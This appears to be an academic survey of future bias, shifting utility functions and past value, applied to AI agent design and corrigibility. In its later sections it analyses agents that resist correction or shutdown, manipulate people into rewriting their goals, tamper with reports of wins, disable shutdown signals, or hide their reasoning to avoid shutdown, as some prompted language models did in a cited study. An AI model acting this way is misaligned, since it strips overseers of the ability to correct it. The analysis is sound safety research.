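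Braddon-Mitchell and colleagues also gave a version of the case to 100 philosophy undergraduates and kept the 75 who answered every comprehension question correctly. Of these, 37 took the first pill, 34 took the second and 19 took both. The researchers conclude that about a quarter of participants are open to the pump. They found no sign that future-biased people are more open to it than risk-averse people, so the results are not evidence against future bias in particular.

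The experiment is weak evidence in either direction. Of the 75 students, 19 took both pills, 18 took only the first, 15 took only the second and 23 took neither, which is about what we would expect if they had decided by tossing coins. The second pill also tests two attitudes at once, because a future-biased student who doesn't mind risk has no reason to take it. And some of the 15 who took only the second pill may have been willing to insure themselves if it added no pain, but not if it added a minute. They might have taken the first pill too if it had added less.

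### Avoiding regret

Greene and Sullivan's *Against Time Bias* (2015) reaches Dougherty's conclusion with a different argument. Braddon-Mitchell and colleagues illustrate it with Freddie and Annie, who both want to chew the same bone and have to take turns. Suppose Freddie is future-biased. If he goes first, then as soon as his turn is over he will wish he had gone second, because his pleasure would still be in the future. If he goes second, he will never wish he had gone first. So if he wants to avoid regret, he will choose to go second, and he may even accept a slightly smaller bone to do so.

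Accepting the smaller bone avoids all regret only if Freddie's bias is absolute. Suppose the larger bone gives him 10 units of pleasure and the smaller one 9, and he gives past pleasure a fifth of its full weight. Between the turns, he would much rather have 9 units ahead of him than 10 behind him, which count for only 2. But after both turns, the larger bone counts for 2 and the smaller for 1.8, so he will mildly regret choosing the smaller bone for the rest of his life. Choosing the larger bone would cause a stronger regret, but only between the turns. The experiments suggest that most people give past pleasures some weight, so they are in the same position.

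It is also unclear why Freddie should change his plans to avoid a regret that he knows will come only from the passage of time. A principle called *preference reflection* would explain why, since it requires people to prefer now whatever they believe they will prefer later. Hedden objects that this principle supports bad reasoning. Suppose Annie can walk to the swamp or to the headland and will be glad of whichever walk she takes. Preference reflection then requires her to prefer whichever walk she expects to take.

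Greene and Sullivan's argument still adds to Dougherty's, because future bias causes trouble when combined with regret aversion as well as with risk aversion. Braddon-Mitchell and colleagues accept that this would count against future bias for someone who believed additivity and was undecided about risk aversion and regret aversion.

### The price of an hour of pain

In his 2015 paper, Dougherty gives an argument that does not depend on risk aversion or regret aversion. It concerns Victoria, who treats five hours of past pain as equal to one hour of future pain and discounts past pleasure at the same rate. He considers what happens when she trades these experiences for other goods.

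On Friday, she is deciding whether to spend an hour on Saturday sunbathing or mowing the lawn. Sunbathing would give her 10 units of pleasure. Mowing would give her 10 units of discomfort, but she values a neat lawn at 15, so mowing is worth 5 overall. She chooses to sunbathe. Once the hour is over, the pleasure counts for only 2 units. The discomfort of mowing would also have counted for only 2, so mowing would now be worth 13. She wishes she had mowed the lawn, even though the sunbathing was as pleasant as she expected and she values the lawn no more than before.

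On Sunday, she volunteers to clear rubbish from a riverbank. The work is unpleasant, and she has decided that five painful hours is her fair share. After five hours, she notices that those hours, now past, count for only one, so she goes back to work. At this rate, she would have to work for 25 hours before she felt she had done enough, and if her bias were absolute, she would never finish. She then goes to a restaurant that asks customers to pay what the meal is worth to them. Before eating, she would pay $50 for fifty minutes of pleasure, but afterwards she leaves $10.

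For the reason given in the last section, giving the past less weight can't disrupt a plan based on a plain sum. Victoria's riverbank plan fails because she aims for a fixed total of sacrifice, and the hours she has already worked count for less when she adds up that total.

Dougherty thinks Victoria is irrational to change her price after the event. His argument has two premises:

1. If an experience is worth a certain amount of some other good to you when it is in the future, it should be worth the same amount when it is in the past.
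2. If you are indifferent between A and B and between B and C, you should be indifferent between A and C.

Suppose a minute of future pleasure is worth a dollar to Victoria. By the first premise, a minute of past pleasure should also be worth a dollar. By the second, she should then be indifferent between past and future pleasure, so she can't rationally be future-biased.

A defender of future bias will reject the first premise. Dougherty accepts that this can be reasonable and claims only that his argument should make people less confident. He supports the premise by appealing to ordinary practice. We don't regret a good meal just because it is over, and he thinks we ignore the timing of a pleasure when we decide what to pay for it. But Dougherty himself cites Caruso's finding that participants wanted 60% more for future tedious work than for work already done.

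The premise also seems less plausible in a case like Parfit's. Suppose Victoria wakes up with no memory of last night. Either she had the $50 meal, or she stayed at home and still has the $50. Anyone who shares Parfit's hope in the hospital will probably hope to find the money. People may instead stick to a price after a meal because the price they would have agreed to beforehand settles what they owe. A future-biased person can follow that rule without giving past pleasure its full weight.

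### Whether the difference is arbitrary

The oldest objection to future bias is that it depends on an arbitrary difference. In Podgorski's version, rational preferences don't respond to differences that give us no reason to care, and whether an experience is past or future gives us none. A follower of Hume can reply that basic preferences don't need reasons. But that reply also applies to someone who would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, because they hate pain on Mondays. Anyone who thinks that preference is irrational but wants to defend future bias has to find something about the past that justifies caring less about it.

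One suggested explanation for preferring that pain be past is that we can't change the past. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, follows Parfit in rejecting this, because we often can't change the future either. Someone certain to be tortured this afternoon would still wish the torture were already over.

Arthur Prior's 1959 article "Thank Goodness That's Over" inspired another defence of this preference, based on the claim that time really passes. If it doesn't, "past" and "future" only describe a position relative to the speaker, like "left" and "right", and it would be strange to care more about pain on one's left. Podgorski replies that even if time does pass, this doesn't explain why the future should matter more. If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past and present exist but the future doesn't, a person should if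 anything want their pleasures to be in the past. The future would be more real than the past only if reality shrank as time passed, and almost nobody believes that.

Podgorski adds a time-travel case in which a patient can have a one-hour operation tomorrow or travel back to the Middle Ages for a two-hour one. Few people would choose the longer operation just because it is in the past. People seem to care about what is ahead in their own experience, whatever its date.

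Perhaps, then, people have a special relationship to their future selves. The philosopher Dale Dorsey defends future bias by appealing to the partiality people feel towards those they have bonds with. But Podgorski points out that we know our past selves better than our future ones and have more to thank them for. Another proposal is that only our future selves depend on us. This is a real difference, but a teacher's students also depend on her in a way that her own teachers don't, and that seems a poor reason to care more about the students' welfare.

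Other defenders rely more directly on intuitions about cases. Chris Heathwood suggests that it is reasonable to prefer any amount of past pain to the slightest future pain. Antti Kauppinen defends future bias only for people who never act on it, which would exclude Dougherty's patient.

Critics have also called the bias inconsistent because people supposedly have it about their own pains but not about other people's. Caspar Hare found that his concern for others was future-biased when they were nearby but not when they were far away, and concluded that it should be future-biased in both cases. The astronaut experiment also undermines the criticism, because when the disliked meals were Freddie's, 77% of people preferred him to have had ten in the past. Greene and colleagues suggest that critics could use the team's other finding instead. If the difference between past and future justified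 the bias, it is hard to see why being in the past should make pain lose so much more importance than pleasure.

This pattern may come from how people imagine events. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reviews research showing that people feel more when they imagine an event in the future than in the past, and that they pay more attention to future events. Both effects should be stronger for bad events. If this is the cause of future bias, the bias seems to be a mistake, since yesterday's operation hurt just as much as tomorrow's will. Alternatively, people may prefer pain to be past because dreading it is worse than remembering it. That preference would be sensible, but it wouldn't be true future bias, because they would only be trying to avoid the dread. The paper's experiments suggest that dread explains at most part of the pattern.

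Parfit also argued that it is hard to defend future bias while condemning *near bias*, the preference for pleasures to come sooner and pains later. If timing alone can't make a pleasure next year matter less than one today, it is unclear how timing could make yesterday's pleasure matter less. Phillips avoids this problem by denying that future bias can be either rational or irrational. She thinks we can judge a preference only if the person who has it could imagine both alternatives from the inside, in enough detail to show what motivates the preference. On this and other assumptions, she argues that no future-biased preference meets this condition. A drawback of her view is that Parfit's hope, which seems reasonable, wouldn't be reasonable either.

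Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the major arguments on both sides, and concludes that intuitions about particular cases may be the best evidence available. The source of those intuitions therefore matters more. If people prefer their pain to be past only because they imagine past pain less vividly, Parfit's case gives little support to a scheme that ignores the past. A designer who wants an agent to have future bias would then need another reason. The designer would also have to keep the agent's utility linear or make sure that the agent is never as unsure of its past as Dougherty's patient.

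## When the agent's utility function itself changes

Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give 10% of his pension payments to charity once he retires. He would like to sign, but expects that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks whether someone facing a choice like this should go by the values he has now, those he will have when the money is paid, or some mixture.

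Parfit's patient dislikes pain equally throughout, and his preferences change only because the pain is now in the past. Fernando, by contrast, will come to care about different things.

### Four designs and a tempting offer

Anja Heinisch's essay *Universal agents and utility functions* describes the three agents mentioned in the first section. The *ignorant* agent uses today's utility function as though it would last, the *hedonistic* agent uses the function it will have at each moment, and the *final-function* agent uses the last one it will have. A commenter adds a *realistic* agent, which judges all future times by today's function but expects its later selves to act on their own functions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses agents closely related to all of these except the final-function agent.

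Heinisch tests her designs on the Simpleton Gambit, devised by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. The agent can have maximal utility for ever if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same action.

Suppose the agent normally earns 0.6 units of utility per step, out of a possible 1. Accepting the offer uses up the present step, and ten more steps follow. The simpleton's behaviour is worth only 0.1 per step by the agent's original function, but the simpleton's own function scores every outcome 1.

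| Design | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 6 | 6.6 | refuse |
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6.6 | accept |
| Final-function | 11 | 6.6 | accept |
| Realistic | 1 | 6.6 | refuse |

The hedonistic agent accepts if at least two steps follow the offer. If only one step follows, the loss at the present step outweighs the later gain. The final-function agent accepts even then, because it judges the present step by the simpleton's function too.

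The ignorant agent refuses only because accepting wastes a step. It expects to go on earning 0.6 per step afterwards, so offering it 0.7 units would persuade it to accept. It would then end up with 1.7 units by its original utility function instead of 6.6. The realistic agent would need an offer of more than 5.6 units.

Heinisch preferred the hedonistic design because the ignorant agent makes plans it won't carry out and the final-function agent takes every opportunity to make itself easy to satisfy. But the hedonistic agent takes many of those opportunities too, since, as a commenter pointed out, it will steer itself towards functions that are generous and easy to satisfy.

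Another example from the comments separates the ignorant agent from the realistic one. An agent sends two messages, each either A or B. Under its original utility function, AA is worth 10, BB 1, BA 0 and AB −1. Between the two choices, a program swaps the values of AA and AB. The ignorant agent sends A, expecting to send A again, but its later self sends B, which gives the worst outcome under the original function. The realistic agent foresees the swap and sends B both times, for a value of 1. The two agents differ in the same way as naive and sophisticated choosers, but here the utility function is rewritten, whereas in that case the discount rate shifts.

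### Why a realistic agent resists correction

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives it a value of 10, the most any policy could achieve. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to play equally good chess either way, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its function because it would stop trying to win after the change.

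Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent that evaluates outcomes with its current utility function will not change that function, provided it modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues later dropped this condition. They proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are optimal under its original utility function, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

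The theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, and it assumes that the agent knows their consequences. The agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins, much as another agent might falsify its record of past value.

The theorem applies to a mistaken utility function as well as a good one. If the designers try to correct a mistaken function, the realistic agent will resist, because the correction makes things worse by its present function. An agent meant to learn its values gradually may stop itself from learning for the same reason.

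### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's answer to Fernando's problem is *utility aggregation*, in which the agent chooses by a weighted average of the functions it has at different times. An option $a$ has the value

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(a,s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, which includes the agent's utility function at every time. $U_{s,i}$ is the agent's utility function at time $i$ in state $s$, and the weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ add up to 1. $P$ stands for the agent's present beliefs.

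Pettigrew averages the utilities of an agent's past, present and future selves, but not their beliefs. The agent's present beliefs should already reflect its earlier evidence, so it doesn't need to consult its earlier beliefs. But if someone decides for a group using only their own values, the other members have grounds for complaint, and Pettigrew thinks the same is true of a person's other selves.

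One of his characters, Aneri, is choosing between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. Police work would frustrate her now, but she expects the job to make her value conformity more. Suppose conservation work would be worth 8 to her now and 8 later, while police work would be worth 3 now and 9 later. If her present and later selves get equal weight, conservation wins by 8 to 6. Police work wins only if her later self gets more than five-sixths of the weight.

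These comparisons require a common scale. Multiplying one self's utility function by ten leaves that self's preferences unchanged but gives it ten times as much weight in the average.

The result can also depend on how finely the agent describes the outcomes. Suppose someone values adopting a child of either temperament, introverted or extroverted, at 2, and not adopting at 3. After adopting, but before learning the child's temperament, they will value the actual temperament at 6 and the other at −2. If they describe the outcome only as "adopting", their later self, who thinks both temperaments equally likely, also values it at 2. The average across the two selves is then 2, so not adopting is better. If they include the temperament in the description, their later self values the actual outcome at 6. The average is then 4, so adopting is better. Pettigrew's solution is to include every detail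 that any past, present or possible future self cares about.

Pettigrew also argues that if a past self made a sacrifice that benefits the present self, the present self is always permitted, and sometimes obliged, to give weight to the past self's values, provided those values were themselves permissible. He bases this on a principle of fairness descended from the work of H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls. Blandine, another of his characters, wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. If her younger self saved for a musical career and the savings now pay for her physics degree, she might be obliged to give some weight to what her younger self valued.

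When an agent's utility function changes, the past can count through the agent's old functions, which is different from counting the stock of value it has accumulated. The agent can give weight to its old functions while ignoring the value it accumulated under them, or count that value using only its present function.

### From paperclips to staples

In a draft paper, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses aggregation to design an AI that lets people change its goals, a property called *corrigibility*. In his example, the AI has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 unit of utility. It can keep its goal and make 500 more, or accept a new goal and make 500 staples, each worth 10 units under the new utility function.

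The AI's present utility function assigns 1000 to keeping its goal and 500 to switching, so an ordinary expected utility maximiser refuses to switch. Its future staple function assigns 1000 to keeping the goal and 5000 to switching. An aggregator that weights the two functions equally values switching at 2750, the average of 500 and 5000, and keeping the goal at 1000, so it switches.

Goldstein gives past functions no weight. If they had some, he notes, there would always be a limit to how far people could persuade an AI to change its goal. Suppose the AI has $n$ past selves that also valued paperclips, and every self has equal weight. Switching then wins if

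$$\frac{500(n+1) + 5000}{n+2} > 1000$$

which means that $n$ must be below 7.

| Past paperclip selves | Keep paperclips | Switch to staples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 2750 |
| 3 | 1000 | 1400 |
| 6 | 1000 | 1062.5 |
| 7 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 10 | 1000 | 875 |

Counting past selves therefore makes an older agent harder to redirect. This calculation treats the whole future as one self. If the agent has several future selves, switching gives higher utility as long as the selves that value staples have more than a ninth of the total weight, so an agent in the middle of its life would still accept the switch.

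The stock of paperclips has a similar effect even if past selves have no weight. With a stock of $S$ paperclips, keeping the goal is worth $S + 500$ and switching is worth $(S + 5000)/2$, so the AI refuses to switch once it has made more than 4000. Unlike in an ordinary plain sum, the stock doesn't cancel out here, because the options lead to different utility functions and only one of them gives any value to paperclips. So anyone who wants an aggregator to stay correctable has to decide how to treat both old utility functions and old achievements.

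Goldstein sets two conditions for the AI to accept a change. It has to trust people to provide the function they promise, and the new function has to give more utility for similar work. The trust condition is easy to meet in his example. If a broken promise would leave the AI with only its 500 paperclips, it accepts when it thinks the promise has more than a 22% chance of being kept.

The sweetening condition is harder to meet. The AI keeps making paperclips unless a staple is worth more than 3 units. If each later correction comes after 500 items of the current product, with 500 more to come, the utility per item has to triple again each time. After ten corrections, each item has to be worth more than 59,000 times as much as the first paperclips. Goldstein suggests starting AIs with dull utility functions to leave room for these increases, but an agent with bounded utility couldn't keep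 increasing it this way indefinitely.

### Gaming by choosing an easier goal

An agent that accepts new utility functions that assign more utility to the same outcomes also has a reason to seek them out. Goldstein's AI could rewrite its own function so that each paperclip is worth 10 units. If it can't do this itself, it could manipulate people into doing it.

Suppose the agent could have made another 500 paperclips in the time it takes to rewrite its utility function. It still prefers to rewrite, by 2750 to 1000, because the new function values the 500 paperclips it has already made at 5000. If its functions counted only future paperclips, it would gain nothing by giving up all production, but it would still give up as many as 409 of the remaining 500 to get the new function. Counting past value makes gaming more attractive here because the agent can raise the value of its past without any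 further work.

A designer could remove the agent's reason to game by rescaling every function so that the best outcome within reach always scores 1, but this would also remove its reason to accept corrections. Keeping the present goal would then score 1 by both functions, so no switch could score higher.

Pettigrew proposes giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the present self's. Goldstein works out how much weight would make the AI indifferent to switching. If the staple function gives the outcome a value of $X$, the weight on the present function has to be

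$$\lambda = \frac{X - 1000}{X - 500}$$

This weight is about 0.889 for staples worth 10 units each and 0.990 for staples worth 100. The more the new utility function values each staple, the more precise the weight has to be. For staples worth 100, a weight of 0.98 would make switching worth 1490, so the AI would again have a strong reason to manipulate people into changing its utility function.

The right weight also depends on how many paperclips the AI has already made. With the weight fixed at 0.889, an AI that has made none values switching to staples at about 556 and staying with paperclips at 500, so it has a reason to seek the change. An AI that has made 1000 values switching at about 1444 and staying at 1500, so it resists. Even the right weight only makes the AI indifferent, so it would refuse to switch if that meant losing a single paperclip.

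Goldstein's other proposal is to penalise effort. The AI averages over its utility functions only for actions that take little effort, which might be measured by the computation they use. It judges all other actions by its present function alone. People can then make the changes they want easy and other changes hard. Elaborate manipulation would take a lot of effort, so the AI would ignore any higher utility that a new function might give it.

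Goldstein acknowledges that this leaves room for small acts of manipulation. Suppose an easy action loses the AI one paperclip but adds one percentage point to the chance of a function that values paperclips at 10 units each. The AI takes the action because it raises expected utility from 1000 to about 1044. Goldstein suggests also limiting how much value new functions can assign to each item. To keep the AI from gaining by this action, the limit would have to be about 1.2 units per paperclip. But if the same limit applied to staples, the AI would refuse to switch to them, since each staple has to be worth more than 3 units. The designer would therefore have to set a separate weight for each new function.

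A series of easy actions can also add up to a difficult one. Goldstein would set the effort limit for a longer plan at the sum of the limits for its steps. This makes the AI's judgement of the plan agree with its judgement of the steps, but it also permits a long campaign in which every step is easy.

### Compensating the agent for the change

Utility indifference, which goes back to Armstrong's 2010 paper *Utility indifference*, is meant to remove the agent's interest in whether its utility function changes. Armstrong imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. A capable AI would try to gain control of the detonator or the person, unless it did not care about the explosion.

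Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. The agent has a normal function $U_N$ and a function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button. If shutting down is worth too little, the agent will pay to prevent the press. If it is worth too much, the agent may do harm on purpose so that its programmers press the button. To balance the two cases, they add a compensation term to $U_S$ that depends on the agent's earlier action $a$:

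$$f(a) = \mathbb E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In the paperclip example, the compensation for switching would be $1000 - 5000 = -4000$, so both goals would be worth 1000. The AI would still make staples after the switch, because its later actions can't change the compensation.

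The designer can't fix this amount in advance. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown would have a new reason to avoid it after winning the lottery. The timing of the forecast also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that sets the amount to what the agent expects once it has reached the button. Under this version, the agent can still have a reason to take a route that avoids the button.

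*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) extends compensation to a change from any reward function to any other. In its example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. It loses a point when it asks someone for identification or when a human check finds that it made a mistake, but humans check only 1% of people. At the bar, it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband.

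Giving everyone a wristband earns the robot 0.99 points per person on average, compared with about 0.50 for judging by appearance. When its task changes, a corrective reward adds the points the robot could still have earned at the door and subtracts the points it would be expected to earn at the bar. The robot then gains nothing from the extra drinks and goes back to judging by appearance.

Goldstein considers aggregation more general than utility indifference because he thinks designers would have to adapt indifference to each new goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula weakens this argument, since it works for any pair of reward functions. But they note that their correction is unstable, because an agent would expect no gain or loss from deleting it.

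Compensation makes the agent naive by design. Soares and colleagues prove that before the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like one that has the normal utility function and believes nobody will press the button. Suppose a compensated paperclip AI has a 90% chance of being switched to making staples tonight. Today it can give up 100 paperclips to buy enough wire to make 300 more tomorrow. It buys the wire, even though this loses 70 paperclips on average.

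Soares and colleagues identify two more serious problems. In one, the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. It won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, because the compensation makes up for whatever $U_S$ loses if they keep running.

The other problem involves a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails nothing, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 if the button isn't pressed. The compensation gives it the same 10 if the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though pressing the button after tails could prevent tails. Soares and colleagues think calculating the compensation differently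 might solve this problem, but they are less hopeful about solving the problem with the machinery.

Goldstein says aggregation does not give agents this incentive to manage the news. That seems true only if the weights cancel the gain from switching. An equal-weight aggregator could arrange to receive a new function that values tails at 10 if the coin lands tails. Tails would then be worth 5 on average, and the toss would be worth 7.5 instead of 5.

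### Later proposals

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. It would have no reason to resist being turned off, but it might manipulate people into turning it off. They argue that designers can overcome this problem.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) first lets the agent refuse any update without losing reward. The agent then has no reason to sacrifice reward to prevent updates in some other way. At each step, its new reward is the reward it would expect under its original goal if it refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent maximises only the present step's reward, so it has no reason to preserve its goal for later steps.

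Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a target, but on the direct route there is a 50% chance that someone will ask it to shut down. It can disable the shutdown signal by taking a detour, which reduces its utility by 2. Going directly is worth 10 under its original goal if it refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 8. With a bonus of 1, going directly and accepting shutdown is worth 11, more than any other option.

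Hudson proves that this works for agents that do not value the survival of their own goals, assuming that agents with different goals produce the same results when they take the same action. The method does not discourage an agent from blocking updates when doing so leaves its utility unchanged, so designers have to make sure that blocking always lowers the agent's utility. Hudson tested the method in small grid worlds and, using only prompts, on language models. The prompts greatly reduced how often models disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training would give a model such a goal.

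Hudson also discusses a 2025 proposal by Elliott Thornley, under which an agent compares only histories of the same length and so would not give anything up to lengthen its history by avoiding shutdown. Hudson objects that this design can reduce performance, and that such an agent acts as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command even when the chance is tiny.

### Penalties that reward self-restriction

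An *impact penalty* reduces an agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world compared with some baseline. The baseline may move, as a *stepwise* baseline does: it is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the previous step. Since this baseline resets at every step, we might expect it to make the agent disagree with its later selves, as restarting utility does.

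*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* instead attributes the problem to penalties that depend on what the agent could do next, as well as on the actual and baseline states. *Attainable utility preservation*, for example, penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve various other goals if it tried. A penalty that depends only on the actual state and the baseline state is an ordinary reward function, even if the baseline moves, and gives the agent no reason to restrict its later choices.

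Suppose a robot needs a master key for a job worth 3 units tomorrow. Having the key would raise what it could achieve on some other goal from 5 to 9, which would incur a penalty of 4, so it would decline the job. But today it can give up 1 unit to make itself unable to use the key for anything else. What it could achieve on the other goal then stays at 5, so there is no penalty and it gains 2 units overall. The robot gives up utility to constrain its successor, as the restarting agent did before its 1000 units arrived.

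A commenter suggests having something outside the agent calculate the penalty as if the agent had not restricted itself. But if the calculation relied on what the agent said about its restrictions, the agent could promise never to do anything with a large penalty.

Removing the agent's own options from the formula does not fully solve the problem either. The agent can't gain by deleting "go south" from its list of actions, but it may gain by leaving its successor's list intact and putting the successor in a state where going south has the same effect as some other action.

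## When present choices bear on the past

The usual reason for ignoring the past is that nobody can change it. David Hume wrote in 1739 that since no action can alter the past, it is not strange that the past never determines the will. Economists say much the same about sunk costs. Under the doctrine Steele (1996) sets out, people should weigh only the costs they can still avoid, all of which lie in the future.

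For an agent whose utility is a plain sum of stock $S$ and future value $F$, the difference between two options $A$ and $B$ is

$$V(A) - V(B) = \big(\mathbb E_A[S] - \mathbb E_B[S]\big) + \big(\mathbb E_A[F] - \mathbb E_B[F]\big)$$

where $\mathbb E_A$ is the expectation the agent uses when it considers picking $A$. The past drops out if the first bracket is zero. That requires the agent's choice neither to cause past events nor to give evidence about them. It also requires that later events can't alter the worth of earlier ones, since otherwise $S$ could still change after the events themselves were settled. Philosophers and AI researchers have questioned all three assumptions.

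### Searching for a way back

Suppose an agent discounts value by 10% a year from its starting date and assigns a 0.1% chance to being able to travel into the past. In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, Armstrong points out that after about 70 years, value has only about a thousandth of the weight it had at the start. A 0.1% chance of going back and doing its work there is then worth as much to the agent as doing the work now for certain. From then on, its best option is to search for a time machine. Some proposed designs discount by 90% a second, and at that rate the search would begin after three seconds.

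The agent keeps its original weights, so in its first year it already wants its later self to search. Dynamic consistency does not prevent the search, because searching follows the agent's original plan.

If the weights also keep growing for dates further before the start, the agent has no reason to wait 70 years. At 10% a year, a date a thousand years before the start has about $6 \times 10^{45}$ times the weight of the starting date. The agent therefore begins its search at once, even if it has only a tiny chance of reaching the Big Bang and affecting what happens there.

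The argument works only if the agent's weights follow calendar dates. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* distinguishes the order of dates from a traveller's *personal time*, the time her own watch shows. If an agent's weights follow personal time, going back gives its utility no extra weight, because its first day in the past is still the next day of its life. It might want to go back for other reasons. One commenter on Armstrong's proposal notes that money sent into the past would have longer to grow, which is true even without discounting.

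### Cutting off past value

Armstrong suggests removing past value from the utility function repeatedly, perhaps continuously. Each time, the designer sets the value of past dates to zero or something small, and compensates the agent so that it doesn't mind the change. Without compensation, the agent would resist, because its current utility function favours a later self that searches. Armstrong also mentions weights that decline towards the past as they do towards the future, so the present would always matter most.

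The cuts make no difference to ordinary choices if utility is a plain sum. But if utility is a curved function of the total, they would also remove the agent's existing stock from that total, and the agent would again make plans and later break them, as it does with restarting utility.

Armstrong admits a loophole. Today still has more weight than any later date, so the agent could build subagents that study time travel for as long as necessary and then return to today with extra resources. To limit this, he suggests capping the utility of any one moment. If today is worth 1 unit and the subagents could make it worth a million, a 0.1% chance of their return is worth about 1000 units. With a cap of 2 units, the same chance is worth 0.001 units. The designer could raise the cap for later dates to leave room for improvement. Since the cap applies to each moment separately, the agent still doesn't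 need to track its stock.

Several commenters deny that the agent would search for time travel. They accept that the prize is enormous, but say that what matters is how much another hour of searching would add to the chance of achieving time travel, not the chance that it is possible. An hour spent on something else might add more. One of them also thinks that 0.1% is too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

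These replies undermine the figure of 70 years, but they mostly just delay the problem. Suppose a year of searching adds $q$ to the chance of gaining one extra year at the starting date. The agent prefers searching to an ordinary year's work once $0.9^t$ falls below $q$. If $q$ is one in a billion, this happens after 197 years. Reducing $q$ by another hundred orders of magnitude adds about 2200 years. The agent eventually searches unless $q$ is zero or shrinks as fast as the weights do. Armstrong doesn't think agents should discount at all, and offers his method for designs that need discounting as a practical tool.

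### Choices as evidence

An agent that is certain it can't affect the past may still learn about the past from its own choices. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A person can take only a closed box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Yesterday, a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both.

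*Evidential decision theory* counts everything that an act would be evidence for. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act would bring about. If $s$ stands for what happened yesterday, the two theories give an act $a$ the values

$$V_{\text{evid}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(a,s), \qquad V_{\text{caus}}(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under the evidential formula, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. *Can you control the past?* explains that a causal theorist assigns some probability to the closed box being full and uses that same probability for both acts. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, whatever that probability is.

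*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes both sides of the disagreement. Richard Jeffrey, an evidential theorist, saw no effective difference between preferring an act and preferring the news that one will perform it, because the agent decides what the news will be. James Joyce, a causal theorist, thinks that someone can wish to learn that she took only one box and still be right to take both.

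### One more shock

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction has already been made but the agent has yet to receive the money, so future bias makes no difference. *Thank goodness that's Newcomb* (Tarsney 2017) describes an agent who has to choose between a greater pain in the past and a lesser pain in the future.

*Future bias in action* contains a story based on Tarsney's case. Aliens called the Predictors have kidnapped someone and given her so many painful electric shocks that she has lost count. Before they release her, they offer her one more. They have already shocked her 10,000 times if they predicted she would accept, and 10,100 times if they predicted she would refuse. They will repair any physical or psychological harm, so only the pain itself is at stake.

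Suppose the Predictors are right 99% of the time and the captive is sure that her choice can't affect what they have done. If she accepts, she should expect to have had 10,001 shocks and to get one more. If she refuses, she should expect to have had 10,099.

| How the captive decides | If she counts past shocks in full | If she ignores past shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | accepts, for 97 fewer expected shocks | refuses, to avoid the last shock |
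| Causal decision theory | refuses, since accepting only adds a shock | refuses, to avoid the last shock |

A captive who follows evidential decision theory and has a partial bias toward the future accepts if a past shock has more than about 1% of the weight of a future one. Her utility is a plain sum, and risk aversion doesn't affect her choice. So an agent that adds up its whole history normally makes the same choices as one that adds up only its future, but in this case they choose differently if both follow evidential decision theory.

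Causal theorists can disagree too. *Bias Towards the Future* cites Tarsney's point that future bias matters to a causal theorist who merely thinks backward causation might occur. With these numbers, a causal captive who counts past shocks in full accepts if she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that her choice causes the earlier number of shocks. If she thought the chance was one in a million, the two predictions would have to differ by more than a million shocks for her to accept.

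Tarsney uses the case to challenge a popular defence of future bias, that it is a useful rule of thumb for creatures who can affect the future but not the past. He argues that if the bias can change what it is rational to do, the direction of causation doesn't justify it. A defender could answer that a rule of thumb can be useful even if it fails in a few strange cases. That seems a good reply for people, who are unlikely to meet the Predictors, but it is less reassuring for an agent whose behaviour others can forecast by running a copy of it.

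The case also depends on the captive having lost count. If she had kept a reliable tally, she would learn nothing new about the past from her choice, and she would refuse on either theory.

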